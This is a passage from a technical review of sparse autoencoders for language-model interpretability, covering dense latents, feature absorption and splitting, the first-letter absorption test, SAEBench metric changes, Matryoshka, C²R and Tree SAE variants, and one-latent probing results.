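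The dense latents in the JumpReLU study need a different explanation, because an L0 below 100 is less than 3% of Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions, whereas k = 256 is a third of GPT-2 small's. The settings in SAEBench span both situations. An L0 of 640 is 28% of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions but 83% of Pythia-160M's 768. If the GPT-2 result carries over, the least sparse Pythia SAEs may contain many latents that act like principal components, and those SAEs' scores would then be weak evidence about top-k at ordinary values of k.

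### Are dense latents in the activations or in the training?

Some dense latents recur across SAEs even at moderate k. In a range of SAEs for GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the two densest latents were always the same. One fired on about 40% of tokens, more strongly later in the text, and the other fired on about 35%, more strongly near the beginning. Both looked as though they would have fired on more tokens if the top-k ranking had not cut off their weaker activations.

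The third, active on about 30% of tokens, had a value between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token and much smaller, apparently meaningless values elsewhere. Gao and colleagues suspect these small values are interference. Another latent, active on about 20% of tokens, fired most strongly on repetitive text such as lists of dates or chess notation, but randomly sampled activations usually looked unrelated. A description based on strong activations would be wrong for much of the activity of these last two latents.

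Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense latents, which fire very often, represent signals that really are present on many tokens. Their main experiment used top-k SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B with 1 billion tokens. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents.

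With the dense subspace removed, the new SAE learned almost no dense latents, but they returned after the control removal. In the original SAEs, the number of dense latents was stable after about the first 100,000 training steps, so longer training doesn't get rid of them.

The result rules out the possibility that top-k training produces a set number of dense latents from any activations, since new ones would then have appeared in the remaining directions. But the dense subspace probably contains much more of the activations' variance than the control subspace, so the result would be the same if training turned every high-variance direction into dense latents. A control matched on variance would help test this. The experiment also used only the last layer, and Sun and colleagues found more dense latents in the last two layers than in the middle of the model.

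It is also consistent with the JumpReLU study. The activations can contain signals present on most tokens, while the training rule determines whether an SAE represents them with a few dense latents or in some other way. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with an L1 SAE to separate the two influences.

### Opposed pairs

Most dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues scored each pair of latents by multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder directions by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, then took each latent's highest score with any other latent. Two exactly opposed latents score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues found none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in top-k and JumpReLU SAEs and in GPT-2 and Gemma.

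A pair of opposed latents is a natural way to represent one line when activations can't be negative. Suppose the amount of some direction is normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. The decoder bias can add 5 on every token, while one latent adds any excess over 5 and the other subtracts any shortfall. One of the two fires on each token, with an average activation of 0.8. A single latent could cover nearly the same range if the bias added only 2, but it would fire on almost every token with an average activation of about 3. L0 would be about the same, but the L1 penalty would be almost four times as high.

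The pair also has an advantage over a single latent in a top-k SAE. If both latents stay off whenever the amount is within 0.5 of the average, they free a slot on 38% of tokens and add an error of only 3% of the direction's variance. A single latent could free very few slots this way, because the amount is rarely close to 2. Both training rules should therefore tend to produce pairs, so finding them is not evidence that hard competition has failed.

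Gao and colleagues had also noticed opposed latents but attributed them to a failure of optimization, in which the less frequent latent cancels stray activations of the other. Cancelling requires both latents to fire on the same token, but *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop abstract, reports that paired latents never fire together. It also reports that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's bias vector, as expected if the bias supplies the average and the pair supplies deviations from it. The evidence comes from different SAEs, but it favours the idea that the two latents represent opposite directions along the same line.

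*AbsTopK* removes the need for pairs by keeping the k activations of largest magnitude, whatever their sign. One latent in such an SAE is positive on "man" and negative on "woman". Using signed latents would not make dense signals any sparser, because a latent that replaced a pair would fire whenever either member had fired, and its frequency would be the sum of theirs.

### What dense latents respond to

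Sun and colleagues used automated tests to sort dense latents into six classes. They ran these tests on JumpReLU SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection, with 16,000 latents per layer of Gemma 2 2B. The classes are therefore not established for top-k SAEs, although JumpReLU and top-k SAEs have similar numbers of dense latents.

| Class | What the latents follow | Test | Where in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
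| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation above 0.4 in either direction | Throughout for the start of the text; before layer 10 for the others |
| Context-binding | Whichever idea is active in the current text | More than 75% of changes under steering go the right way | Mostly middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | More than 0.2 of the encoder's length lies in ten such directions | Last layers |
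| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a first letter | Last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts firing with a score above 0.75 | Early layers |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | Various layers |

The position latents are the easiest to understand. Predicting a full stop requires information about how far into the sentence the current token is, so this information is useful on every token. The paragraph latents did not respond when Sun and colleagues inserted extra line breaks for formatting, which suggests that they track real paragraphs rather than the line-break character. But distances from the last full stop and the last line break are correlated, and the tests often can't distinguish sentence latents from paragraph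 latents. Some of these latents may combine both distances.

In the last layer, 114 latents promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter, and 21 of them are dense. Those 21 are a fifth of the layer's dense latents, which implies about 105 in total, or 0.6% of that SAE. That percentage is ten times the maximum in the JumpReLU study, but the number of dense latents is only slightly higher. If dense latents cover a fixed subspace, as Sun and colleagues believe, their number shouldn't grow much with width, so percentages from SAEs of different widths aren't comparable.

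Another 40% of the dense latents in that SAE are nullspace latents. The tokens they fire on suggest no meaning, but one opposed pair closely tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing the pair's direction lowered that uncertainty. The effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues froze the scaling factor that the model applies to its activations before predicting, so this direction seems to control the model's confidence through the scaling. Removing other nullspace latents had almost no effect on uncertainty.

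Sun and colleagues found only one opposed pair of dense latents that simply reconstructed the directions of greatest variance, and the pair had no evident meaning. For this model, Delisle and Tan's top-k SAEs also have two latents close to the first principal component. But in all ten models they studied, including this one, another 38 to 106 latents point partly along that component, so the component is at least partly a distributed feature, if it is a feature at all.

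### Latents whose meaning changes with the text

Context-binding latents fire on long runs of tokens and look specific within any one text. In one document, a latent in layer 12 fired on facts about casinos, while its opposed partner fired on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents fired on healthcare and on a press conference. Given examples of the first latent from a single text, a language model wrote descriptions such as "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series". Given examples from different texts, it wrote vague descriptions, such as references to specific named entities.

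To test whether the model uses these latents, Sun and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B continue texts of at least 400 tokens. They generated one continuation normally and two with steering, in which they removed both latents' directions from the activations and then added one back at twice its earlier strength in that text. A second language model judged whether each continuation was closer to passages on which the first latent had fired or to passages on which the second had, or whether this was unclear. For some pairs, more than 75% of the changes in judgement went in the intended direction. Sun and colleagues considered only pairs with at least 40 changes. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a success rate that high would occur in about one in a thousand cases, so selecting the best pairs probably doesn't explain the result.

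The meaning did not transfer between texts. For the 11 best pairs, the judge answered "unclear" 2% to 5% of the time when its examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% of the time when they came from other texts.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the model uses these directions as registers to track which of two ideas is currently active. If so, a latent could have the same function in every text while standing for different ideas. But they can't rule out that each latent represents a general property too abstract for people or language models to name. In either case, a description of the form "fires on X" can't be right for all texts, however good the SAE is.

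### Penalizing frequent latents

If dense latents are artefacts, it makes sense to train them away. Smith and colleagues added a second term to the JumpReLU penalty, so that the total is in effect

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\left(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\right),$$

where $f_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. If $f_0$ is 10%, a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens incurs 1.01 times the ordinary penalty, one that fires on 10% incurs twice the penalty, and one that fires on 50% incurs six times as much. A purely quadratic penalty would be simpler, but it would put so little pressure on rare latents that both ends of the frequency distribution would shrink towards the middle.

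They tested this on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 latents. The penalty largely eliminated dense latents without visibly changing the rest of the distribution. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty but still compared favourably with top-k and Gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had suggested earlier that Gated SAEs might already reconstruct about as well as an SAE can without dense latents, in which case dense latents would explain the advantage of the newer designs. Removing them made reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that they explain only a little of this advantage.

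Smith and colleagues measured interpretability by weighting each latent's score by how often it fires, which gives the average score of the latents active on a typical token. The weighting can change the result a lot. For example, if an SAE has 131,072 latents and an L0 of 80, and 78 of the latents each fire on 20% of tokens and score 0.2 while the rest score 0.8, the ordinary average is 0.80 but the weighted average is 0.68.

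The unweighted average scores showed no clear pattern, though top-k and Gated SAEs scored slightly higher. The weighted averages fell for nearly all SAEs as L0 rose. With the new penalty, these averages began to rise again at high L0, which Smith and colleagues can't explain. At low L0, Gated SAEs had the best weighted averages. This slightly supports training with an L1 penalty, although Gated SAEs also use a threshold to select latents.

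The penalty may not bring latents any closer to the model's features. Smith and colleagues worry that it may just split each dense latent into several less frequent ones that are equally hard to interpret, and they suspect the same of Gated SAEs. This would be consistent with the JumpReLU study, where Gated SAEs had few latents with a frequency above 10% but many above 1%. The unchanged frequency distribution doesn't rule out such splitting. If each of 78 latents with a frequency of 20% became ten latents with a frequency of 2%, the resulting 780 latents would make up only 0.6% of the SAE and be easy to miss on a plot.

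A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the work that introduces the penalty, raises a related objection. If dense latents form a basis for a subspace that the model uses on most tokens, splitting them moves the SAE further from the model's features even when interpretability scores improve. Sun and colleagues also take their results as a reason not to penalize dense latents. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that some dense latents may be legitimate and others pathological, and a penalty on frequency alone can't distinguish them.

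### Which dense latents represent one feature

Few dense latents meet the strict standard of firing when, and only when, one feature is present. The best candidates are the latents that track position in the text and the pair that tracks the model's uncertainty. But these features are quantities, and each latent in an opposed pair covers only half of its feature's range, so it is more accurate to treat the pair as a single unit.

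The interpretations of the alphabet and meaningful-word latents are more doubtful. The latent for R has a clear effect, since 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with that letter. But it fires on 16% of tokens, far more than the share of English words that begin with R, so it can't be firing only when such a word comes next. For the meaningful-word latents, a score of 0.8 is the average of the share of tokens they fire on that are meaningful words and the share of tokens they don't fire on that aren't. About a fifth of the cases therefore don't fit the description.

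Context-binding latents have no single fixed meaning. They look mixed because they fire on different topics, but if they are registers, that variety comes from the texts rather than the latent. The first-token and repetition latents in GPT-2 are closer to being truly mixed, because their weak activations seem unrelated to their strong ones.

Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found. They expect some of the rest to be noisy sums of sparse features. Others may span the right subspace without matching its individual features, because when several features are present on most tokens, an SAE can reconstruct them equally well from combinations. The same workshop abstract supports this second possibility, reporting that an SAE retrained from a different random start recovered the dense subspace but not the individual dense latents.

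## Features that split or are absorbed as sparsity changes

Dense latents fire too often for a short description to fit them. Absorption instead makes a latent with a simple description stay off on some inputs that fit the description. Explanation scores rarely detect this, so researchers need a feature whose presence they can check on every input. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues built a test around one such feature, the first letter of a word. The measurements below all use some version of this test.

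### The first-letter test

The test uses single tokens of English letters, with or without a leading space. Each prompt gives the language model a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then a new token whose first letter it must supply.

1. Record the model's activations at the new token. For each letter, train a linear classifier (the probe) on 80% of the tokens to recognize that letter, and keep the other 20% for testing. The probe serves as the reference for where the feature is present.
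2. Find the latent that best predicts the letter on its own. This is the letter's main latent.
3. Look for splits. Train classifiers on the best one, two, three and more latents. If one more latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, it counts as part of a split and joins the main latents.
4. Collect the misses, which are test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires.
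5. For each miss, estimate how much the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average for the other letters, would fall if each latent were zero. The token counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

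The third step separates splitting from absorption by how many tokens a latent covers. Suppose 1,000 tokens start with L, and the main latent fires on 900 of them and on nothing else, for an F1 score of 0.947. A second latent that fires on ten of the 100 missing tokens raises F1 by only 0.006. It would have to cover about 56 of the missing tokens to count as a split. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a latent for lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L" easily met this standard: adding the second raised F1 by about 0.08, and no further latent added as much as 0.01. Chanin and colleagues don't necessarily consider such a split a fault, since both latents are easy to find and describe.

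Chanin and colleagues' main example of absorption comes from an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its main latent for S had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Zeroing it had an effect of more than 6 on the model's preference for S, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent's decoder direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been relying on the latent's S component and not on something else about the word.

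The cosine threshold is a weak test. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, about one random direction in nine has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with any given probe. Chanin and colleagues describe the threshold as a quick filter to apply before the slower test of each latent's effect. That second test makes the measure conservative, since it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent still fires weakly. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that the model has already moved information about the letter from the token to the position where it will make its prediction.

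### From a count to a graded score

In simulations, absorption sometimes weakened a general latent without turning it off, and the original test would not count these cases. Chanin and colleagues trained a small L1 SAE on data in which a general feature was present whenever a specific one was, and the general feature varied in strength. When both features had strength 1, the general latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1. It turned off completely when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. In another simulation, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general latent fired at 0.67 when both were present.

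For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a graded score. Let $M$ be the amount of the probe's direction that the main latents write on a token, and $A$ the amount that the absorbing latents write. The score is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}.$$

If the main latents supply 1 unit and the absorbing latents supply 3, the score is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A token scores zero if the main latents supply at least as much of the direction as the activation vector contains. The SAE's score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

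SAEBench had used an intermediate version in its first release, in December 2024, so there are three definitions of absorption:

| | Original test | SAEBench, December 2024 | SAEBench, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main latents | All off | Fail to classify the token | Supply less of the probe's direction than the activation contains |
| Absorbing latents | One, with a clearly dominant effect on the model | One, supplying at least 40% of the direction | Any number, supplying any positive amount |
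| Minimum cosine similarity with the probe | 0.025 | 0.025 | None |
| Result for a token | Yes or no | Yes or no | 0 to 1 |

The choice of version can determine whether a token counts as absorption. Suppose the activation contains 4 units of the probe's direction, with 1 supplied by the main latent and 1 by each of three other latents. The original test detects no absorption because the main latent fires, and the December version detects none because each of the other latents supplies only 25% of the total. The March version gives a score of 0.75.

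The March version can also count contributions unrelated to absorption. Suppose the main latents supply 4 units of a total slightly above 4, ten unrelated latents each add 0.1 by chance, and ten others each subtract 0.1. The unrelated contributions cancel out, but the score includes only the positive ones and comes to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. This effect should grow with L0, because more latents are active, so it can't explain why Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0.

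### Effects of L0, width and training time

The broadest evidence on sparsity comes from JumpReLU SAEs. Chanin and colleagues tested the public Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Both splitting and absorption became more common as L0 fell, and absorption was also more common in the wider SAEs. They found no obvious pattern across layers.

At low L0, the main latents seldom fired on the wrong letter but missed many tokens with the right one, and at high L0 the reverse was true. On average, F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though no SAE matched the probe. The best L0 differed by letter, and for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest available.

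Karvonen and colleagues extended the width comparison to Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and absorption again worsened with width. These SAEs use JumpReLU, which does not rank latents, so they can't show whether ranking causes absorption.

SAEBench's suite provides the cleanest sweep for top-k and batch top-k SAEs. Absorption fell as L0 rose and increased as width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, in every design except Matryoshka, where width had only a minor effect. The trends therefore hold whether k or a penalty sets L0.

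A simulation by Chanin and colleagues suggests how a small k can encourage absorption. They trained a batch top-k SAE with k = 2 on 12 features. The general feature occurred on 40% of inputs, the specific one on 60% of those, and each of ten independent features on 15% of all inputs. An average input therefore contained 2.14 features, slightly more than k. With full absorption, the 24% of inputs containing both the general and specific features need one latent for the pair instead of two, which lowers the average to 1.90, below k. The SAE learned a clear absorption pattern, as the theory predicts when few latents can be active.

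Jin and colleagues report numbers for ordinary and batch top-k SAEs with 65,536 latents and k = 100, trained on Gemma-2-2B. They describe their measure as how often the main latents fail to fire when a more specific latent is present, so it is closer to the original rate than to SAEBench's graded score. The last two columns give the total number of main latents for the 26 letters, including splits.

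| Layer and training tokens | Absorption, top-k | Absorption, batch top-k | Main latents, top-k | Main latents, batch top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, 500 million | 0.268 | 0.199 | 35 | 29 |
| Layer 12, 1 billion | 0.299 | 0.215 | 33 | 30 |
| Layer 20, 500 million | 0.133 | 0.109 | 41 | 35 |

Batch top-k had less absorption and less splitting in all three comparisons, though each figure comes from a single run. This may be because batch top-k can use fewer latents on easier tokens and more on harder ones. If so, a fixed limit on each token causes more absorption than the same average limit applied across a batch.

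The evidence on training time is weaker. In the December release of SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues noted that absorption increases with training. Jin and colleagues also found that doubling the training data raised absorption at layer 12 for both designs. But five runs of the batch top-k SAE at 500 million tokens had a mean absorption of 0.191 with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.024, so a rise from 0.199 to 0.215 could easily be due to chance.

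### How the ranking of L1 and top-k reversed

The December release seemed to offer direct evidence that hard competition causes absorption. Karvonen and colleagues compared their own L1 and top-k SAEs, trained on similar numbers of tokens, along with Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs. They concluded that the field's move to top-k and JumpReLU had significantly worsened absorption, especially at the low L0 values commonly used. They warned that the JumpReLU SAEs had trained for much longer, which could explain some of their absorption.

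In March 2025, Karvonen and colleagues reported the opposite of their first result. The L1 SAEs in the new suite had the most absorption of all seven designs. This suite used the April 2024 recipe for L1 SAEs and the same hyperparameters for every design. After inspecting the earlier SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues attributed the first result to the many dead latents in the L1 SAEs.

This explanation is plausible because dead latents make an SAE narrower in effect, and narrower SAEs have less absorption.

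But both the recipe and the metric changed between the releases, and the new metric may put L1 SAEs at a disadvantage. A token can score above zero only if the main latents supply less of the probe's direction than the activation contains. The L1 penalty shrinks every activation, so an L1 SAE's main latents should fall short more often than a top-k SAE's, even without absorption. When they do, any positive contribution from another latent raises the score, whereas under the December thresholds a contribution had to reach 40% to count. Scoring the December SAEs with the March metric, and the new ones with the December metric, would show how much of the reversal came from each change.

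The theory and the simulations with deep trees of features both support the later result, so L1 SAEs probably have at least as much absorption as top-k SAEs at the same L0. The size of the difference is uncertain.

In SAEBench, better reconstruction did not always come with less absorption. SAEs trained with p-annealing consistently had less absorption than Gated SAEs, although Gated SAEs preserved the language model's predictions better.

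### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and trains several nested groups of them to reconstruct the activation vector. In the version that Jin and colleagues trained, the groups contained the first 2,048, 8,192, 16,384, 32,768 and all 65,536 latents. If $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from group $j$ alone, the main loss is

$$\sum_j \|x - \hat{x}_j\|_2^2.$$

The batch top-k rule still keeps only the largest latent activations in each batch. But the smallest group is trained to reconstruct as much of the input as it can without the other latents, which favours general latents in that group.

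In the earlier example of the word "short", "starts with S" and "is the word short" each have strength 1. Suppose there are two groups, and the smaller one contains the general latent but not the specific latent.

| | Error of the smaller group | Error of the whole SAE | Slots used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Full absorption | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Absorption still frees a slot, but it now adds 1 to the loss because the smaller group loses its only latent for the word. If the freed slot goes to another latent outside the smaller group, that latent must reconstruct a feature with a strength above 1 for absorption to lower the loss overall. In an ordinary top-k SAE, reconstructing any feature still left out would lower the loss.

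This protection doesn't apply when the general and specific latents are in the same group, because absorption then carries no extra penalty. The smallest group is also itself a narrow SAE, so its latents should tend to hedge, mixing in traces of features that have no latent in that group.

In SAEBench, Matryoshka batch top-k SAEs had the least absorption, most clearly at an L0 between 40 and 200 and in the widest SAEs. At an L0 above 200, they were often no better than other designs across the benchmark as a whole. Averaged over five runs by Jin and colleagues, absorption was 0.036 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.191 for ordinary batch top-k SAEs. The Matryoshka SAEs' reconstructions were slightly worse, scoring 0.9597 instead of 0.9621 for how well they preserved the model's output, which means about 6% more distortion remained.

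Hard selection therefore doesn't make high absorption inevitable, since the same rule at the same k can produce a fifth as much. Competition between latents may still contribute to absorption, because the additional losses might outweigh a pressure towards it that the ranking still creates. The comparison does show that ordinary top-k training has no incentive to keep a general latent active once a more specific one can replace it, and L1 training has none either.

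### Penalizing similar latents

The C²R method of Jin and colleagues leaves the groups out and adds a penalty on pairs of latents. For each latent $i$, it finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and adds a term proportional to

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\|z_i\| + \|z_j\|\big).$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, with negative values set to zero. $\|z_i\|$ is the square root of the sum of latent $i$'s squared activations over the batch. To save computation, training applies the penalty only every fifth step and searches for similar latents within random subsets of 8,192 latents.

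Suppose a batch has 90 tokens with only the general feature and 10 with both features, all at strength 1. With separate latents, the norms are √100 = 10 and √10 ≈ 3.2, for a sum of 13.2. With full absorption, they are √90 ≈ 9.5 and √20 ≈ 4.5, for a sum of 14.0. Full absorption therefore raises the sum of norms, but it lowers the L1 penalty on the same batch from 110 to 104.

The sum of norms doesn't prevent all absorption, though. If a quarter of the general feature moves to the specific latent, the sum falls to 13.0, below its value for separate latents. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on a condition, which was met by 88.1% of the absorbing pairs they examined in their trained SAEs.

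The weight $\rho^2$ closes this gap in the example. Separate latents have perpendicular decoder directions, so their penalty is zero. It is about 0.8 when a quarter of the feature has moved and 7.0 at full absorption. Most of the pressure thus comes from penalizing similar directions, which is also the idea behind OrtSAE, an earlier variant of batch top-k. The two methods had similar results over five runs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with k = 100:

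| | Absorption | Main latents per letter | Preservation of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch top-k | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.9615 |
| Batch top-k with C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka batch top-k | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.9597 |

Matryoshka had lower absorption than C²R in this comparison, although Jin and colleagues write that C²R's was the best. C²R's advantage is that it reduced absorption by about two thirds without harming reconstruction. The differences in splitting are tiny, since 1.10 and 1.04 main latents per letter amount to about 28.5 and 27 latents for the whole alphabet.

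C²R also reduced absorption in an ordinary top-k SAE from 0.268 to 0.075, and the number of main latents from 35 to 28. The comparison has no L1 baseline, so we can't tell from it whether C²R would help an L1-penalized SAE as much.

Jin and colleagues weight their penalty on pairs of latents by similarity, so that it spares unrelated latents. When they removed the weight and penalized pairs regardless of similarity, absorption was just as low, at 0.052, but preservation of the model's output dropped from 0.963 to 0.844.

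The penalty may also separate features that actually have similar directions. The average latent in the C²R SAEs has a cosine similarity of 0.099 with its nearest neighbour, compared with 0.333 in ordinary batch top-k SAEs. The same number of random directions in this space would average about 0.09. Some related concepts probably share part of their direction in the language model, so an SAE with almost no similarity between latents may misrepresent them. Jin and colleagues raise a version of this concern themselves.

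### Making a specific latent depend on a general one

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build the hierarchy into the architecture. Each latent below the top level has a parent and can fire only if that parent fires. The loss sums the reconstruction errors at successive levels, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. Every few thousand training steps, the method moves dead latents to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly.

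In a tree of latents where turning off a general parent also turns off its more specific children, a child cannot fully absorb its parent's feature. Partial absorption is still possible because the parent only has to be above zero. A latent can also absorb a feature from a general latent elsewhere in the tree.

Cao and colleagues trained SAEs with about 24,600 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, at L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar results, both with less splitting and absorption than ordinary top-k SAEs at every L0. At a width of about 6,000, Tree SAEs did better than Matryoshka SAEs on both measures, but at 49,000 they were about equal. This study has no L1 baseline either.

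Matching Pursuit SAEs had considerably more splitting and absorption than ordinary top-k SAEs, possibly because of how they select latents. On the word "short", a latent that combines the general feature with the word-specific one matches the activation vector better than a separate latent for either. Matching Pursuit picks the combined latent first and subtracts its contribution, which leaves nothing for the general latent to represent. So the selection method can affect absorption even when the number of active latents is similar.

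Dead latents complicate the Tree SAE results, as they did the first SAEBench comparison. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their SAEs have many more dead latents than other designs, so some of the low absorption could come from having fewer working latents. In one test, moving dead latents to new parents reduced the share of dead latents almost to zero, but that run used an auxiliary loss at every level, while the main experiments used one only at the first level.

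Earlier work identified a general latent by checking that it fires whenever a more specific one does. The study also found that this check can easily give false matches, because a dense latent passes it for many unrelated latents. One dense latent with no clear meaning fired on 20% of tokens and appeared to be the parent of most of the interpretable latents. Weak activations cause the same error. A latent for words such as "weekdays" and "morning" also fired faintly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political parties wrongly appeared to be its child. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both decoder directions to be among the five most similar to a probe trained on the specific concept. By this stricter standard, Tree SAEs contained far more valid pairs than the other designs.

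### The limits of spelling

All these absorption scores concern the first letters of words. Spelling suits the test because the correct answer is always known. But it is an unusual hierarchy, since a word always starts with the same letter, whereas a text about algebra may not count as a text about mathematics. The simulation with 5% exceptions suggests that absorption also affects looser hierarchies, though less severely. None of these results measure how common absorption is among features for topics or intentions.

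Even for spelling, the results depend heavily on the language model. Jin and colleagues compared batch top-k SAEs with the same width and k and found absorption of 0.147 for Llama-3-8B but only 0.007 for Qwen3-8B. In SAEBench, the small model Pythia-160M also showed a substantially different pattern from Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that small models represent spelling and similar concepts only weakly. A low score may therefore reflect how the language model represents spelling as much as the quality of the SAE.

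Averages also hide large differences between letters. In one batch top-k SAE, absorption was below 0.1 for rare letters such as Q, J and X. The test averages over only 26 letters and gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight. An SAE is more likely to have a separate latent for a common word than for a rare one, so absorption could affect a larger share of ordinary text than the score implies.

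Treating the probe as the truth can also produce false positives. If the probe relies partly on directions specific to the word "short", the latent for "short" will have a positive similarity with the probe even if it has absorbed nothing. Chanin and colleagues guard against this by checking that the latent affects the model's spelling. SAEBench dropped this check so that it could score every layer, and its March version also dropped the minimum similarity and the minimum contribution. Its scores are therefore better suited to ranking SAEs for the same model than to estimating how many words absorption affects.

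One can also defend absorption as an efficient description of a hierarchy. The word "short" starts with S, so when a latent for "short" is active, activating a second latent for "starts with S" adds no information. Leaving the second latent inactive makes the code shorter, and the reconstruction is just as accurate. On this view, the general latent means "starts with S, and no other active latent already encodes this".

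The reader has no list of the words a general latent misses, so finding every word that starts with S would require the general latent and all the specific ones that have absorbed part of it. Chanin and colleagues point out that this makes latents unreliable for detecting bias or deception, where a missed case matters. Absorption also makes an explanation of the model's behaviour much longer, because it has to include all those specific latents.

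They suggest that researchers might recover the list from the SAE's weights. In their simulations, both batch top-k and L1 SAEs showed the predicted pattern, in which the general latent's encoder direction has a negative component along the specific feature. This sign may be less dependable in top-k SAEs, however, because the ranking can turn off a general latent even without that negative component.

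## Tests on named concepts and on the effects of removing a latent

Besides spelling, researchers have tested latents using labels for professions, languages, topics and facts about cities. Some tests measure whether a single latent can detect a labelled concept. Others remove or replace latents and measure what changes.

### Finding a concept in one latent

One-latent probing is the simplest form of sparse probing. It starts with examples labelled by whether they have a concept, such as French and non-French text. The tester finds the latent whose activation best separates the two groups, then fits a classifier to that latent alone. If the SAE has a single-feature latent for the concept, the classifier should be almost perfect.

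A latent can be an almost perfect classifier and still represent more than one feature. For example, a latent that fires on both Korean text and HTTP requests would separate Korean from French perfectly, because neither group contains HTTP requests. The classifier also sets its own threshold, so, as Chanin points out, firing more often than it should doesn't lower a latent's score.

Gao and colleagues tested latents from GPT-2 small on 61 yes-or-no tasks. For each task, they fitted a classifier to every latent and kept the one with the lowest loss. Top-k SAEs generally did better than L1 SAEs at the same L0, and both did much better than single entries of the activation vector.

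Karvonen and colleagues used 35 tasks from five datasets for SAEBench. They averaged each latent's activation over each text of up to 128 tokens and picked the latent whose average differed most between a task's two groups of texts. Among SAEs with about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, L1 SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the best accuracy of all seven designs. Accuracy on these tasks was the only one of the benchmark's eight metrics on which L1 SAEs did best.

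### Why the two results differ

In SAEBench, L1-penalized autoencoders outperform top-k autoencoders only above an L0 of 200, which makes the conflict between the two studies smaller than it looks. Neither study reports an advantage for L1 at the sparser settings that researchers usually choose.

The two studies also measured different quantities. Gao and colleagues fitted their classifiers to pre-activations, so their result concerns encoder directions, and a top-k latent could score well on a concept without ever reaching the top k. SAEBench uses the final activations. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 0.5 on positive reviews and 0.2 on negative ones. A ReLU keeps both values, and a classifier can put its threshold between them. If a latent needs 0.6 to reach the top k, both values become zero and the classifier can't use them to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

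Averaging over tokens makes weak activations matter more. In a text of 100 tokens, a latent that fires at 0.2 on half of them has the same average as one that fires at 10 on a single token. L1 SAEs with a high L0 have many weak activations, which hurt them in the n-gram explanation test but could help them here.

Batch top-k SAEs seem to fall behind at high L0 for some reason other than losing weak activations, since a larger k lets more of those through. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained batch top-k and JumpReLU SAEs on 1 billion tokens from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Both were poor at sparse probing when L0 was low, but the JumpReLU SAEs did much better at high L0. They suspect that JumpReLU's separate thresholds for each latent explain the difference. An L1 SAE also has a separate bias for each latent, so the same explanation might apply, though they didn't test one.

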